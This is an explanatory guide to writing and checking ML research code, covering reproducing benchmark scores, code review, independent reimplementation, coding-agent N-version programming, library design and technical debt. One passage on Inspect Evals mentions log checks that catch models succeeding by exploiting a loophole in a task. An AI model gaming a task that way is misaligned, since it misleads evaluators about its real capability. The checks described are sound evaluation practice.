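An evaluation harness can save every reply and its score, which makes later comparisons much easier. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) published all its raw prompts and predictions because developers were still using non-standard prompts.

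### When the paper reports 71% and the new code gives 68%

Suppose a paper reports that a public model answers 71% of 500 questions correctly, and a researcher's new evaluation code gives 68%. The standard error of the new score is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 500) = 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 64% to 72% and includes the published figure, so the researcher may be tempted to call it a match.

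That would be a mistake if both programs used the same 500 questions. Biderman and colleagues distinguish between variation from drawing new questions and variation from the same model answering the same questions again. The 2.1 points measure the first kind, which can't explain a difference on identical questions. If the model always gives the same reply to a question, the scores should agree almost exactly, and the researcher has to explain why one program counted 355 correct answers and the other 340.

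If the model's replies vary, the number of questions on which the programs disagree helps show whether the gap could be chance. Suppose 65 questions went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. Chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five. If 15 went from right to wrong and none went the other way, chance would produce the same gap only about one time in 16,000, so a fault in the code would be much more likely.

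The researcher can look for the cause in this order:

1. **Exchange the replies.** If the paper's replies are public, run them through the new grader. A score of 71% clears the grader and points to the prompts or the model. A score of 68% points to the grader.
2. **Check the averaging.** Suppose the test has 100 history questions and 400 science questions, and the model gets 76% and 66% right. Counting every question equally gives 68%, but averaging the two subjects gives 71%. In *MMLU reproducibility issue*, a user named ykoreeda (2023) reported that averaging the subjects didn't reproduce the leaderboard's figure. Biderman and colleagues say the official MMLU score counts questions equally, and that the choice can move it by several points.
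3. **Compare the exact prompts.** Include spaces, worked examples and the order of the options.
4. **Read the questions that changed.** Fifteen correct answers in an unexpected format would explain the whole gap.
5. **Check the model version and settings.** A company may have updated the model since the paper appeared.

If the paper reports only the 71% score, the researcher can ask its authors for the model's replies or test the new code on a second model with a published score. If both models' scores differ from the published ones by three points in the same direction, that suggests a difference in the evaluation code, though it doesn't show which program is wrong.

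The calculation changes if the researcher also trained the model. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. If each score comes from a single run, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a gap of 3 points is unremarkable. If each score is the average of five runs, the standard error falls to 1.3 points, and the same gap is worth investigating.

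How long to search for the cause of a discrepancy depends on the planned experiment. A researcher looking for a 20-point effect in a first experiment can probably write down a 3-point discrepancy and proceed, but a researcher who plans to claim a 2-point improvement in a paper can't.

### When a match or mismatch misleads

New code can fail to match a reference result because the reference is wrong. In November 2023, a user of Hugging Face's leaderboard showed that Mistral-7B had correctly answered "10" to a question from DROP, a reading test, and then kept generating text. The leaderboard's program compared the whole output with the expected answer and marked it wrong. The leaderboard team confirmed the fault in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023) and said it had found others in the DROP scoring. Anyone with a correct scorer would have got a different number from the public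 one, and might have added the fault to their own code to make the two match.

A match can also mean that both programs contain the same mistake. This is likely if the researcher copied the difficult parts from the reference code instead of writing them from the description, or if both programs call the same faulty library. Code from a coding agent may not be independent either, because the agent may have seen the reference code during training.

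Tuning can hide a bug too. OpenAI advises researchers to fix bugs before they adjust settings, because settings chosen for faulty code may partly compensate for the bug. Even changes to settings that have no effect can produce a match with the published result by luck. Suppose the published score is 71%, a bug holds the new code's true score at 68%, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher who tries ten useless changes should expect the best run to score about 71%.

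Researchers can guard against this by copying the settings from the paper before the first full run and not changing them afterward. If they have to tune, they should then test the code on a second published result without changing anything, because a lucky run on the first result doesn't make a match on the second more likely.

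## Code review and independent reimplementation

A colleague can check research code by reading it or by reimplementing the analysis and comparing the results. A reviewer sees what the code does and has to judge whether it is right. Someone reimplementing the analysis works only from its description, so a difference in the results can reveal a gap in the description as well as a bug.

Suppose a paper describes its refusal rate only as the share of replies that were refusals. The original script counts 380 refusals among 1,000 replies, 50 of which are empty, and reports 38%. A reviewer may notice that the script counts empty replies as compliance, find this reasonable and move on. A colleague who rewrites the script from the paper's description has to decide what to do with empty replies, and leaving them out gives 380 out of 950, or 40%. Both programs work as intended and fit the description,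 because it doesn't specify how to treat empty replies.

| Problem | Running the code again | Reading the code | Writing it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing file | Finds it | May find it | Finds it only if the file holds data |
| A grader that misses curly apostrophes | Misses it | Finds it if the reader thinks of apostrophes | Finds it if the new grader handles them |
| An exclusion that the paper doesn't mention | Misses it | Finds it if the reader compares code and paper | Finds it, because the totals differ |
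| A description with two possible meanings | Misses it | Often misses it | Finds it if the two authors choose differently |
| Prompts that don't measure what the paper claims | Misses it | May find it | Usually misses it |

### Review rules that research groups use

The Institute for Disease Modeling (IDM), which simulates how diseases spread, sorts its projects into tiers. IDM's *Processes* requires all code for Tier 1 and Tier 2 projects to go through pull requests, and at least one other person must review each request before it is merged. Pull requests are optional for Tier 3. Authors may request an AI review only in addition to the human one.

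IDM's developers aim for changes of fewer than 100 lines, except when they add a major feature. Basili and Selby's professionals would take about an hour to read a change of that size carefully. A group that copies the tiers should move a project to a higher tier when other people start to rely on its results. Otherwise, code that began as a quick experiment may never get reviewed.

The pull request template for a software project at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has sections for the author's approach, the alternatives they considered and their testing. The alternatives are especially useful in research, because a reviewer who reads "I counted empty replies as compliance but considered leaving them out" can disagree with the choice without having to find it in the code.

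### How Inspect Evals checks evaluations

Inspect Evals is a collection of AI evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute created with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Volunteers wrote many of them from published papers. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) explains that these volunteers worked in pairs and checked each other's code on part of the data. Maintainers required unit tests for custom graders and read logs to make sure a model or a person could complete the tasks.

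Contributors also had to investigate any result that differed from the reference by more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common because authors often hadn't published settings such as temperature.

Under Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist*, the contributor of a new evaluation supplies three kinds of document:

- a summary of a code review
- a report on whether the evaluation's name, data and scoring fit what it claims to measure
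- an analysis of each tested model's logs

Coding agents can draft all of these, but a human maintainer reads the code before merging it. Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md* describes the checks on the logs, which look for correct answers marked wrong because of their format, failures caused by missing software, and models that succeeded by exploiting a loophole. Someone who read only the code could easily miss all three.

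The contributor also writes an evaluation report with the scores of about three models and any human score from the original paper. Each model runs on the whole data set or on as much of it as $5 buys, whichever is cheaper. Under the instructions, fewer than 20 samples is too few. But even with 20, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 385 samples. A $5 run may therefore be too small to reveal a modest scoring error, though it can reveal a broken tool.

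The maintainers of Inspect Evals consider the full checklist too demanding for most small changes. According to their *Technical Contribution Guide*, they also no longer accept code for new evaluations. Developers instead keep the code in their own repositories and add an entry to the Inspect Evals register. Each entry points to one fixed version of the code, and the submitter vouches for that version, which makes the submitter's own review more important.

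### What a CODECHECK certificate confirms

*CODECHECK* (Eglen and Nüst, 2026) describes a scheme of the same name in which a volunteer checker, usually during publication, runs the authors' code on their data and compares the results with the paper's. If they differ, the authors can fix the code or data and the checker tries again. Once the results match, the checker writes a public report.

Nüst and Eglen demonstrated the CODECHECK scheme with 25 reproductions. Researchers can also obtain a certificate in exchange for checking someone else's code, according to ZBW's *Codecheck*.

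A CODECHECK certificate confirms less than a code review can, because CODECHECK's first principle is that checkers "record but don't investigate or fix" problems. A checker could therefore certify the refusal-rate script without noticing the apostrophe bug.

The organisers said in *CODECHECK* (F1000, 2021) that expanding the scheme would require more volunteers, and more computing power for demanding jobs. Machine learning researchers can reduce the computing needed by supplying saved model replies or trained weights, so that the checker reruns only the scoring and analysis. The certificate should then state that nobody repeated the training.

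### What to read in one hour

A reviewer can read only about 100 lines carefully in an hour, so the author should point out the lines that produce the headline number. It makes sense to read the code in the order it processes the data, because an early mistake affects every later step.

1. **Data split, 15 minutes.** Find where the code separates training data from test data, then search the training file for a few test prompts. If the study compares models, check that they all received the same prompts.
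2. **Grader, 20 minutes.** Read the grader and then about 20 replies with their labels, including some of each label.
3. **Exclusions, 10 minutes.** Write down the number of examples before and after each step that removes any. If 1,000 prompts produce only 800 labels, ask what happened to the other 200.
4. **Aggregation, 10 minutes.** Check what the code divides by and whether it averages over replies, topics or runs. Recalculate one number by hand.
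5. **Plots, 5 minutes.** Check that each label belongs to the right data and that the figure uses the latest results.

Plots come last because the author can usually correct them in minutes, whereas a test prompt in the training data may require retraining the model. The times are only a guide. If a study involves no training, the reviewer has no training split to check and can spend longer on the grader.

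### Double programming in clinical trials

Statisticians in clinical trials use a form of independent reimplementation called double programming. They write a plan that defines the outcomes, the patients to include and the statistical methods. Two programmers then each write a program from the plan, without copying the other's code. They compare the resulting data sets and tables automatically and trace each difference to a mistake in one of the programs or an ambiguity in the plan. This takes a lot of time, so companies often reserve it for the most important results.

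Independent reimplementation can catch a data-recoding error only if both programmers start from the original data. In the COPD trial that JAMA retracted, a recoding error swapped the treatment groups. A second programmer who recoded the groups from the original data would probably have found the opposite effect, and comparing the two results would have exposed the swap. If the second programmer had started from the recoded file, both programs would have given the same wrong answer.

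For the refusal-rate study, the second programmer could start from the saved replies and a written definition of a refusal. The two programmers should compare the label for each reply before they compare the rates. After recording the differences, they should read each other's code, because a mismatch doesn't show where the error is. The dispute over supercooled water lasted for years partly because one group couldn't inspect the other's program.

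### Nine seismic packages that disagreed

Independently written programs can disagree far more than their users expect. *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (Hatton and Roberts, 1994) compared commercial packages that process seismic recordings, which oil companies use to decide where to drill. Rival companies had developed the packages in secret, so each had implemented the same published algorithms separately. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) reports that nine packages received the same data, and that a 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and every setting.

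After reading in the data, the packages agreed to within 0.001%, or about six significant figures. By the fourth comparison point, the spread in their results was about 8%. At the last point, where geologists start to interpret the data, the spread was about 100%, which left roughly one significant figure of agreement, although some of the geologists' deductions needed two or three.

Rounding explains little of this, because one package's results agreed to four significant figures when it was run on different computers. Hatton and Roberts reported several of the discrepancies to the developers, who found a fault each time and eliminated the discrepancy by correcting it. Some results had also shifted by one or two time steps, a typical sign of counting from the wrong position in a list. The researchers followed up only some of the discrepancies, so they couldn't show that faults caused all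 of them.

Although the companies had better than average quality standards, their own testing had missed faults that comparing the packages exposed. The faults did not all come from one package, since different packages were furthest from the rest at different steps. A company that had used one respected package as its reference would have inherited that package's errors.

The packages disagreed two to seven times as much on another 20 algorithms, whose details varied between companies. Part of the extra disagreement reflects deliberate differences in method rather than mistakes. A researcher therefore has reason to write down the exact definition of a refusal before anyone writes a second grader, so that the remaining differences are more likely to be errors.

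### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The more independent two programs are, the more convincing their agreement is. If each fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are unrelated, both will fail on one input in a million. Engineers have relied on this reasoning in N-version programming, which runs several separately written programs and accepts the majority's answer.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more inputs and compared the outputs with those of a program they trusted.

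Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

About half the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of 0° but forgot to check for 180°. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry. They don't blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

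Comparing outputs with a second program would still have flagged about 98% of the failures. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input only about 2% of the time. One unreliable program caused half of all the failures, but even without it, a comparison would have missed at most 4% of the rest.

Independent reimplementation offers less protection in research than in a test with a million random inputs, because a study usually has one data set. If that data set triggers a mistake that both programmers made, their results may agree perfectly.

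### A second version from the same AI model

Coding agents make it easy to produce a second version of a program, but different agents make some of the same mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On 429 of the million inputs, two or more of these 48 programs failed together, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

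Many of the agents made the same geometric mistake. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much too large.

Using a different agent system helped only a little. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same system and 55% of pairs from different systems.

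Ron and colleagues still recommend combining programs, because taking the majority vote of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That reduction depends heavily on one program, which caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares programs from the same model with programs from different models, using 12 models and 224 programming contest problems. The table shows the improvement from majority voting as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

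| Number of programs | All from one model | From at least two models |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 27% | 44% |
| Five | 24% | 44% |

Changing the programming language helped less than changing the model, and changing the prompt made little difference, even though one prompt requested unconventional solutions. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 patterns, but most had the same underlying cause.

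The study left out the largest frontier models and the problems that most programs solved, so its figures may not apply to current models on routine research code. Stronger models in the study made mistakes that differed more from those of other models, but repeated attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests.

These figures describe voting, whereas a researcher comparing two programs can investigate every disagreement. As an invented example of how shared mistakes affect this comparison, suppose that 20 of 100 original programs are wrong and that every correct one gets a matching second version. If a colleague writes the second versions and repeats the mistake in one of the 20 wrong programs, 81 pairs match and about 1% of those are wrong. If the model that wrote the originals also writes the second versions and repeats the mistake in ten, 90 pairs match and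 about 11% of those are wrong. This is why a match from the same model deserves less trust than one from a colleague.

A researcher who uses an agent to write the second version should choose a different model from the one that wrote the original. The agent should receive the written description and the original data, but not the existing code or its tests. A person should settle any ambiguity revealed by comparing the two versions. A person should also label some replies by hand, because both models may misread the same kind of reply.

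### When each check is worth its cost

A one-hour code review is worthwhile for almost any result that the author shares with people who may build on it. For example, suppose a follow-up experiment has a 20% chance of containing a serious error and a 50% chance that someone builds on it, and that building on a flawed result would waste 100 hours. Serious errors would then waste an average of 10 hours, so the review saves more time than it takes if it catches more than 10% of them.

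An independent reimplementation makes more sense for a headline claim, and it can usually be limited to the core analysis. Reimplementing the steps that turn saved replies into the final number might take eight hours, compared with 40 for the whole project. In the cost model, serious errors in a paper's main result waste an average of 54 hours. If reading the code catches half of these errors, the expected waste falls to 27 hours, and the eight-hour reimplementation is worthwhile if it catches more than 30% of the errors that remain. For the follow-up experiment, the expected waste after a similar reading would be only five hours, so the same reimplementation would take longer than any time it could be expected to save.

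If an agent writes the second version and a person spends two hours investigating the differences, the break-even point for the main result falls to about 7%. Even a second version from the same model might catch that many errors. But if the two versions match, the researcher still needs someone to read the grader and a sample of replies before publication.

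## Single-file implementations and modular frameworks

The way an author divides up code affects how easily a reviewer can find the lines behind a result. A single-file implementation puts everything specific to an algorithm or model in one file. A similar algorithm gets its own complete file, even if most of the lines are the same. A modular framework splits the code into components that several algorithms share, such as a training loop and a store of recent data.

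### One change in two libraries

CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 are libraries of reinforcement learning algorithms, and both include PPO. CleanRL uses single files, while Stable-Baselines3 is a framework. Suppose a researcher wants to change how PPO calculates the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the agent expected. The usual calculation, which the documentation page *compute_gae* sets out, works backwards from the last step:

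δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

Here r is the reward, V is the agent's estimate of its future score and A is the advantage. The settings γ and λ give later steps less weight. If the game ends at step t, the terms for step t + 1 are zero. For example, if the reward is 1, both values of V are 10, γ is 0.99, λ is 0.95 and the advantage at step t + 1 is 2, then δ is 0.9 and the advantage at step t is 0.9 + 0.9405 × 2 ≈ 2.78.

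The researcher wants to keep δ between −1 and 1 so that a single large value can't dominate an update. In simplified code, this takes one extra line.

```python
advantage = 0
for t in reversed(range(num_steps)):
    delta = rewards[t] + gamma * next_values[t] * not_done[t] - values[t]
    delta = delta.clip(-1, 1)                        # the new line
    advantage = delta + gamma * lam * not_done[t] * advantage
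    advantages[t] = advantage
```

In CleanRL, this loop is in the same file as the rest of PPO. In Stable-Baselines3, the researcher has to follow the calculation through three files. `ppo.py` uses the advantages to update the network, `on_policy_algorithm.py` collects the agent's experience, and `buffers.py` contains the loop. Editing the loop there also changes A2C, another algorithm that uses the same buffer. To avoid this, the researcher can write a new buffer class with the altered loop and pass it to PPO.

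| | CleanRL | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|
| Code to read | One file of about 330 lines | Parts of three files |
| Code to edit | One line | One line in the shared buffer, or a new buffer class |
| Side effects | None | Changes A2C too, if the researcher edits the shared buffer |
| Using the change for simple control tasks, Atari games and robots | The same edit in three files | One edit |

When a game runs out of time, `on_policy_algorithm.py` adds the estimated value of further play to the last reward, a step that someone reading only `buffers.py` can miss. In the earlier time-limit example, this raises the last reward from 1 to 100. If the researcher clipped the rewards inside the loop instead of δ, the code would cut this 100 back to 1 and reintroduce the time-limit error.

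CleanRL's basic PPO file incorrectly treats an episode that reaches its time limit as if it had ended normally. A reader can see this without opening another file, but still has to recognise it as a problem.

### The arguments for each design

In *CleanRL*, Huang, Dossa and colleagues (2021) argue that modular libraries hide the small details that affect reinforcement learning results. They say a researcher using another library has to understand an average of 7 to 15 files, which can contain thousands of lines of code. CleanRL's Atari version of PPO has 337 lines. It differs from the basic version by about 30 lines, which contain nine details specific to Atari.

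They also report that invalid action masking, which stops an agent from choosing forbidden moves, took about 40 lines in CleanRL and would take over 600 in a modular library. They chose this example themselves, and Huang had already co-written a paper on the technique. Some of the extra lines make the library's classes more general so that other algorithms can use the feature. The comparison is therefore a fair guide to the work needed for one experiment, but not for supporting a feature for many users.

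Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Stable-Baselines3* that highly modular libraries force new users to learn the whole structure before they can change anything, and that self-contained files are hard to maintain because they duplicate code. They compromise by sharing widely used components, such as buffers, while limiting how much code someone must understand to modify an algorithm. They keep experimental algorithms in a separate repository so that the main one stays stable.

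Stable-Baselines3's developers wrote automated tests that run 95% of the code, although Basili and Selby's experiment suggests that such a figure is weak evidence of correctness. They also compared their agents' learning curves with published results, which is more convincing evidence. In the process, they discovered that PyTorch and TensorFlow implement one optimiser differently. They also found that changing a constant from 0.00001 to 0.0000001 made a big difference to one algorithm's results. Every user of the framework benefits from that work, whereas someone who writes a new file may have to discover the same details again.

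In the README, Stable Baselines3's developers hope beginners can experiment "without being buried in implementation details", while CleanRL's developers want researchers to see those details. Both aims are reasonable, because someone who needs a baseline for a new game has less use for the details than someone inventing a rival to PPO.

The gradient-accumulation bug illustrates the risks of both designs. It affected everyone who relied on Hugging Face's default loss, but one fix could reach them all. Projects that had the same mistake in their own code each had to fix it themselves.

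There is some statistical evidence that duplication is risky. *Clones in Deep Learning Code* (Jebnoun, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) compared 79 deep learning projects with 79 traditional ones. Copied code was more common in the deep learning projects, where it was also more likely than other code to have defects. The riskiest copies were those with added, deleted or changed lines, like the ones CleanRL's developers make when they adapt PPO to a new kind of task.

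However, developers may copy the kinds of code that are most error-prone anyway, such as the code that builds a model. Jebnoun and colleagues also didn't compare single-file libraries with frameworks. The rest of the evidence consists of developers' arguments for their own designs and the histories of their projects. A controlled comparison would measure how long researchers take to make the same change in each design and how many silent errors they introduce.

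### How Hugging Face changed its approach

Hugging Face's Transformers library contains code for hundreds of models, and its developers have tried to combine the two designs. In 2022, Hugging Face's *Don't Repeat Yourself* defended a policy of putting all the code that calculates a model's output in one file. The developers had copied the code for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, more than 50 times.

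The policy addressed a problem with outside contributions. If all models shared one attention file, a volunteer who fixed a bug in one model might break 100 others. The developers also couldn't predict what a standard attention function should look like, because researchers kept inventing new kinds of attention. And since research teams rarely change a model after publishing it, the developers expected few changes that they would have to make in every file.

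Some fixes had to go into several files, so the developers marked copied code with a comment naming the original, and a tool kept the copies identical. The developers also ran about 20,000 tests a day to check that users could use all the models the same way.

The policy worked badly for research that changed one component across many models. A new attention method called Performer could in principle have replaced attention in every existing model, which would have meant adding more than 100 files. Hugging Face decided not to include Performer.

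Copying also made new models laborious to add. Hugging Face's *Modular transformers*, documentation from 2024, says that contributions rarely had fewer than 3,000 to 5,000 lines, much of it boilerplate. The developers' solution was to let contributors write a short modular file that borrows from existing models. A program expands this into a complete single file. For example, the GLM model's file contains these lines:

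```python
class GlmMLP(Phi3MLP):       # the same as in the Phi-3 model
    pass
```

The program turns them into about 20 lines of ordinary code. Maintainers review the short file, while users read, debug and run the long generated one. Hugging Face's *Add a model with modular transformers* warns contributors never to edit the generated file, because the next run of the program will overwrite their changes.

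The short file also makes small differences easy to see. Llama and OLMo 2 both rescale values inside the network, but Llama rounds them to lower precision before multiplying by the weights, and OLMo 2 rounds afterwards. This difference is explicit in OLMo 2's modular file. In a conventional framework, a shared class would need an extra setting for it, and even people who only wanted to understand Llama would have to read that setting.

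Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025) describes the effect of modular files in a library of about a million lines and more than 400 models. Model files grew by about 362 lines a day before the change, and the modular files grow by about 25, roughly one-fifteenth as fast. The system's designers made this before-and-after comparison, and they assume that generated code needs no maintenance. The comparison measures how much less code people have to write and review, but not whether the models contain fewer bugs.

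Many models still have no modular file, and one short function that encodes token positions appears in more than 70 files. Someone fixing 70 copies by hand, with a 98% chance of getting each one right, would have only a 24% chance of getting them all right. With CleanRL's three PPO files, the chance would be 94%. Generating the files from modular ones avoids this problem, but an error in a model whose code is reused in many others can spread to all of them.

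The developers have also started to share more code between models where the differences don't affect what a model is meant to compute. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), the basic version of attention stays in each model's file, while faster versions now come from a common interface. Developers therefore no longer have to add each new speed improvement to every model.

Separate files also let models drift from the library's conventions, some of which only reviewers knew. One model passed its tests but crashed when someone split its layers across several processors. Hugging Face's *mlinter* (2026) describes a tool that checks for about 15 such mistakes without running the code. Coding agents now do much of the work of adding models, and they can't follow unwritten conventions, so the tool gives them an explanation and an example for each rule. It checks the structure of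 the code and can't tell whether a model's calculations are correct.

### nanoGPT and its speedrun

A small shared program can avoid the problem of keeping many copies up to date. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT trains a small language model with about 300 lines of code for the model and about 300 for training. In 2024, Keller Jordan started a public speedrun based on it, in which entrants compete to train a model to a fixed loss fastest on eight processors. The record time fell from 45 minutes to under three within about a year.

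Each entrant starts from the current record, so there is one main version to improve. The program is short enough for entrants to read in full. Each run saves a copy of the code with its results, which gives outsiders a detailed history to study. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, an April 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, classifies contributions by whether they came from people or AI agents.

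In the speedrun, unlike in most research, a change that harms training usually shows up as a higher loss. But a bug that lets the model see future tokens would lower the loss and might look like a record, so other entrants would have to find it by reading the code. Entrants can alter the algorithm freely, but the rules don't let them make the test easier by changing the training or validation text.

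### Shared frameworks in safety research

Many safety researchers study existing models without changing their training. Their experiments need much of the same code to send prompts, retry failed requests, save replies and grade them. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, provides this code and lets researchers supply their own tasks and graders. For the refusal-rate study, the researcher would write the prompts and the grader, and Inspect would handle most of the rest.

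Hughes and Perez released a similar repository called safety-tooling, which includes code for querying and fine-tuning models. Researchers add it to a project as a Git submodule, which is a link to a specific version of another repository. Updates, including bug fixes, don't affect an experiment until the researcher installs them. Maintainers can test and review the shared code without requiring every project that uses it to meet the same standards.

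Hughes and Perez recommend a separate folder for each experiment and tell researchers not to worry about duplicating code there. A folder that contains the exact script and settings makes an old experiment easy to repeat when a reviewer asks about it. In extended project mode, they move the core functions out of these folders so that all experiments use the same version.

Sharing evaluation code can also make a mistake more convincing. If a framework recorded failed requests as empty replies, ten groups using it could all report refusal rates that were too low, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. One commenter on Hughes and Perez's guide recommends minimizing the number of libraries you use without understanding them. Researchers who use a framework can reduce the risk by reading its logs, including some failed requests.

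### When to choose each design

A single file is a good choice when one or two people are changing one algorithm. They can see the whole calculation, and few other people will have to copy their fixes. Once ten projects use the same grader or data loader, sharing it becomes more attractive because a fix can reach all of them at once. Testing the shared code also becomes more important, since a bug in it can affect every project.

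The expected lifetime of code matters mainly if people will keep changing it. A single file with fixed library versions is enough to rerun a finished experiment three years later. Code that has to support new models every month benefits more from a shared framework, provided the framework makes them easy to add. *MOLT* (2026) notes that some training frameworks need three pieces of dedicated code for each new family of models. Its own framework avoids this for more than 60 families by using ordinary PyTorch models.

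If an experiment changes only the inputs, such as the prompts or the model under test, a framework saves time and keeps the rest of the procedure constant. It can do the same when an experiment replaces a component that the framework was designed to make replaceable. For example, *torchtune* (2026) describes a library that lets researchers compare several fine-tuning methods with the same data and optimiser. A single file is usually easier for researchers who want to change the order of the training steps or how the steps fit together.

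One project can use both designs. A researcher with a new fine-tuning method for reducing refusals of harmless requests could write the training algorithm in a single file, then use the modular framework Inspect to measure the refusal rates of the original and fine-tuned models. The training code would be easy to change, and Inspect would run the same test on both models.

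## Technical debt and when to refactor

Code structure that suits the first experiment can slow down later ones. In a 1992 report quoted in Cutter's *Ward Cunningham*, the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing first-time code to borrowing money. He argued that a little debt speeds up development if programmers soon repay it with a rewrite, but that until they do, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest".

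*Managing Technical Debt*, an article in Communications of the ACM, points out that programmers now apply the term "technical debt" to more than first-time code. In *Technical Debt*, Fowler finds it useful to ask whether programmers took on a debt deliberately, and whether doing so was prudent or reckless. A researcher who hard-codes a file path in a first probe takes on debt deliberately, and usually prudently.

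### Where the metaphor doesn't fit research

Unlike a bank loan, which must be repaid whatever happens to the purchase, technical debt in research code creates extra work only when someone works on the code again. If an experiment fails after two days and the researcher deletes the script, the shortcuts saved time and caused no later work. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, write that "not all debt is bad, but all debt needs to be serviced". That is true of the systems they maintained at Google, which ran for years, but a deleted script needs no maintenance.

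The debt metaphor also leaves out silent errors, which don't slow the work down. Tidy code can still contain the apostrophe bug, so refactoring doesn't replace tests or review.

### The refusal-rate script after a year

Sculley and colleagues describe many forms of debt from their own experience but don't measure how common each one is. Some, such as feedback loops in which a model influences its own future training data, mainly affect products. Four others are easy to imagine in the refusal-rate script after a year of additions.

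The first is **glue code**, which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. Sculley and colleagues suggest that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% glue code. Suppose the script now tests models from five companies. One company's package returns a string, another returns a list of text blocks, and a third returns nothing when a safety filter blocks the request. The grader, the retry code and the plotting code each handle these cases, so adding a sixth company means editing three files. Sculley and colleagues recommend wrapping such packages in a common interface, which here would be one `ask_model` function that always returns the same kind of record.

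**Dead experimental branches** are the remains of ideas that someone tried and abandoned. The script's main function might now begin like this:

```python
def refusal_rate(replies, grader="v3", old_parser=False, skip_empty=True,
                 translate=False, first_line_only=False, paper_mode=False):
```

Five on/off switches and three graders allow 96 combinations, of which the researcher may have used four. A colleague who turns on `first_line_only` for a model that apologises in its first line and refuses in its second will get a refusal rate that is too low. Sculley and colleagues give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental branches. They advise reviewing the branches periodically and removing unused ones. The deleted code can still be recovered from version control.

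**Configuration sprawl** occurs when a researcher accumulates settings files, perhaps 40 of them, by copying each from an earlier one. If 31 of them cut replies off at 200 tokens and nine at 500, a comparison of two models may partly measure where their replies were cut. Sculley and colleagues recommend writing each configuration as a small change from a previous one, so that the differences are easy to see.

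```python
base = {"model": "model_a", "max_tokens": 500, "temperature": 0, "grader": "v3"}
run_b = {**base, "model": "model_b"}      # only the model differs
```

They also recommend automatic checks for unused settings, and code review for configurations as well as code.

Entanglement means that changing one input changes everything else. Suppose two models each refuse 40% of requests. The grader recognises 95% of the first model's refusals but only 80% of the second's, because the second model phrases them more politely. If the grader never mistakes an answer for a refusal, it reports refusal rates of 38% and 32%. Changing the model also changed the grader's accuracy, which created the difference of six percentage points. Refactoring can't fix this, because the problem comes from how the models write, not how the code is organised. The researcher has to label a sample of replies from each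 new model by hand.

### Debt comments in machine learning projects

Nobody can measure technical debt directly, so researchers count the comments in which programmers admit to it, such as "TODO: make efficient". *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software* (Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) compared 318 machine learning projects with 318 non-machine-learning projects, all in Python.

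| | Machine learning projects | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comments that admit debt | 1.87% | 0.92% |
| Median time until debt appears | 10 days | 1,405 days |
| Chance that code is still free of debt comments after a year | 36% | 90% |

The gap between the medians of 10 and 1,405 days probably exaggerates the difference. More than 70% of the code in the other projects was still free of debt comments after four years, so the medians seem to cover only debt that appeared. The machine learning projects also had shorter histories, which left less time for late debt to appear. The chances after one year are a fairer comparison, and they still differ greatly.

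The counts depend on software that sometimes misclassifies comments. When Bhatia and colleagues read 611 flagged comments, they set aside 40% as false alarms or too vague to classify. After checking three other explanations one at a time, they attribute the higher rate in machine learning to the way people develop it. But machine learning code also changed much more often, which may account for part of the gap. Some programmers may also be more willing to admit their shortcuts.

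*23 Shades of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (O'Brien, Biswas and colleagues, 2022) collected 68,820 code comments admitting technical debt from 2,641 machine learning projects and classified a sample of 856. Of those that fit a general category, 41% were about missing features or poor performance, 26% about code that was hard to read, and 10% about known defects.

They also sorted the comments into categories specific to machine learning. Data handling was the largest, at 31%. Another 17% revealed gaps in the developers' knowledge, as in "does this handle N-dim tensors correctly?" Such a question deserves more attention than a complaint about untidy code, because it may point to a silent error. Searching a project for these comments before publication takes a few minutes.

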